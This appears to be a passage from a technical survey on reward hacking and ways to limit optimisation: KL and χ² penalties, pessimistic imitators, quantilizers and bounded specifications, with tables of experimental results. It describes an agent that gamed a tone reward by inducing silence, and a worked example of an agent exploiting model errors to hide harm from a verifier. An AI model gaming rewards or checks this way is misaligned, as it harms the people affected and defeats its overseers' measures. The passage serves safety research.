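A designer usually has only a learned imitation of the trusted behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a policy can stay close to the imitation while being far from the people it imitates. If doctors never prescribe a certain combination of drugs but the imitation prescribes it 1% of the time, a policy identical to the imitation has zero KL divergence from the imitation and infinite KL divergence from the doctors.

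An ideal Bayesian imitator has this problem in unfamiliar situations because it cannot rule out behaviour it has had no chance to observe. As in Cohen and Hutter's analysis, every theory has a twin that differs only after some unprecedented event, when the doctors in the twin theory start pursuing the agent's objective. If the twin takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the original's weight. Switching to its own objective after the event then adds about 14 nats, once, to the agent's divergence from the imitator, even if the doctors would never behave that way. More records help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

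Their proof concerns an idealised imitator, so they also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, it did so less reliably.

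Another language model judged the reference's conversations better than the agent's 85% of the time with a budget of 10 nats and 89% of the time with 20. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a real policy within 10 nats of human teachers could consistently stay silent only if at least about one teacher in 22,000 did. Cohen and colleagues consider even that implausible. Once the agent had established silence, continuing it used little of the budget, so silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget. The predicted mechanism is clear in the experiment, although there were only three training runs at each budget, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned too little.

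Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any credible theory. It selects credible theories by the same rule as the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues. If three credible theories give an action probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true theory is among the credible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people it imitates. The exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble instead where a catastrophe is possible.

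### Counting the states a policy reaches

A policy can also choose nearly the same actions as the reference and still end up in very different states. In a simulation of patients with diabetes, giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes blood glucose far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. It also replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is the average under π of the ratio of π's occupancy to the reference's, minus 1. The χ² divergence penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

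Suppose the score and the true reward have a correlation r under the reference policy. Put both on a scale where the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The part of the score that the true reward does not explain, score − r × true reward, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives

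true gain ≥ [score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r

For a quantilizer that makes a single decision, χ² is 1/q − 1. The table applies the bound to normally distributed scores with r = 0.8 and lists gains in standard deviations.

| Fraction q | Gain in score | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −4.13 |

The guarantee is strongest at moderate optimisation and disappears with further optimisation, even though the score keeps rising. To find that point, a designer must know r, which can't be worked out from records if the true reward includes counterfactual harm.

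Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed rewards in five environments. The diabetes policy's reward, for example, prioritised the cost of insulin over the patient's health. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty weight. Higher values are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², states and actions | Trained on true reward |
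|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without them, and the χ² penalty did better than the usual KL penalty in every environment. This is good evidence for comparing states as well as actions. But choosing the best penalty weight required access to the true reward.

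*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and maximises a pessimistic lower bound on the true gain over the reference, much as relative pessimism does. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how much a policy can learn. It instead steers training towards flat optima, where small changes to the policy barely affect the score, on the theory that the score is more accurate there. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that this theory requires extra assumptions, such as a true reward that changes smoothly, so it gives no general guarantee.

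### Specifications that can be fully satisfied

In their proposal for guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues want bounded specifications, which a policy can satisfy completely. Once a verifier has proved that expected harm is below a limit, there is no reason to push the harm score lower. This removes the pressure to exploit the model only if nothing else in the objective rewards exploiting it.

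Consider an agent that maximises task reward subject to a harm limit of 0.25. It treats patients with intensity x, which earns a reward of x and does true harm of x². With an accurate model it chooses x = 0.5. Suppose it can also move patients to a badly modelled ward, which lowers the harm score by z without changing true harm, and costs 0.2z in reward. The agent now maximises

√(0.25 + z) − 0.2z

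and the best choice is z = 6, which allows x = 2.5. The modelled harm is exactly 0.25, while the true harm is 6.25, or 25 times the limit. The search for errors continues because every reduction in the score leaves room for more reward. It would stop only if the agent's favourite policy were already within the limit.

The designer could also bound the task by asking for a reward of at least 0.5 and a harm score of at most 0.25. The honest policy satisfies both conditions, so the agent doesn't need to move anyone, but dishonest policies satisfy them too. The result therefore depends on how the agent chooses among the policies that pass. Suppose it picks at random from the passing policies in a base distribution where 20% of all policies truly meet the specification and another 1% pass only because of model errors. About 5% of its choices will then be false passes. If the task is harder and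 only 0.1% of policies truly meet the specification, while 1% still pass because of errors, the share of false passes rises to 91%.

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that picks any option whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of true utility and have sufficiently heavy tails, raising the threshold eventually brings no gain in average utility, because nearly all the options that pass do so because of errors in their scores. Bounded specifications therefore work best for modest tasks that many ordinary policies can perform. Laidlaw and colleagues object more fundamentally that constraints move the difficulty from specifying a reward to specifying the constraints.

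### The price in lost performance

A limit on optimisation gives up real improvements along with false ones, and it gives up the most where good policies differ most from the reference policy. If a model had no errors and the quality of a million policies followed a normal distribution, the best policy would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would average 2.7, losing 45% of the possible gain. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the χ² penalty on states and actions kept 84% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward in traffic control and 86% in glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation.

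In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that avoiding catastrophe requires some limit on an agent's capabilities. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, whereas random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable results.

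It is difficult to choose how strongly to optimise a policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which the reference policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the score overrates rare, poor outputs, light optimisation raises the true reward to about 0.67, but stronger optimisation lowers it to 0.40. A designer who could see the true reward would stop at the peak, but nobody can locate that peak if the true reward includes harm that can't be observed.

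In the same example, these limits fail when the largest error is on an output that the reference already produces often. Optimisation then makes the policy worse from the start, and even a tightly restricted method ends with a true reward of about 0.04 and a score of 0.87. A quantilizer has the same weakness. At q = 0.3, it could give every patient a treatment that doctors choose 30% of the time. Staying close to standard practice therefore gives little protection if the model underestimates how well patients would recover without a common treatment.
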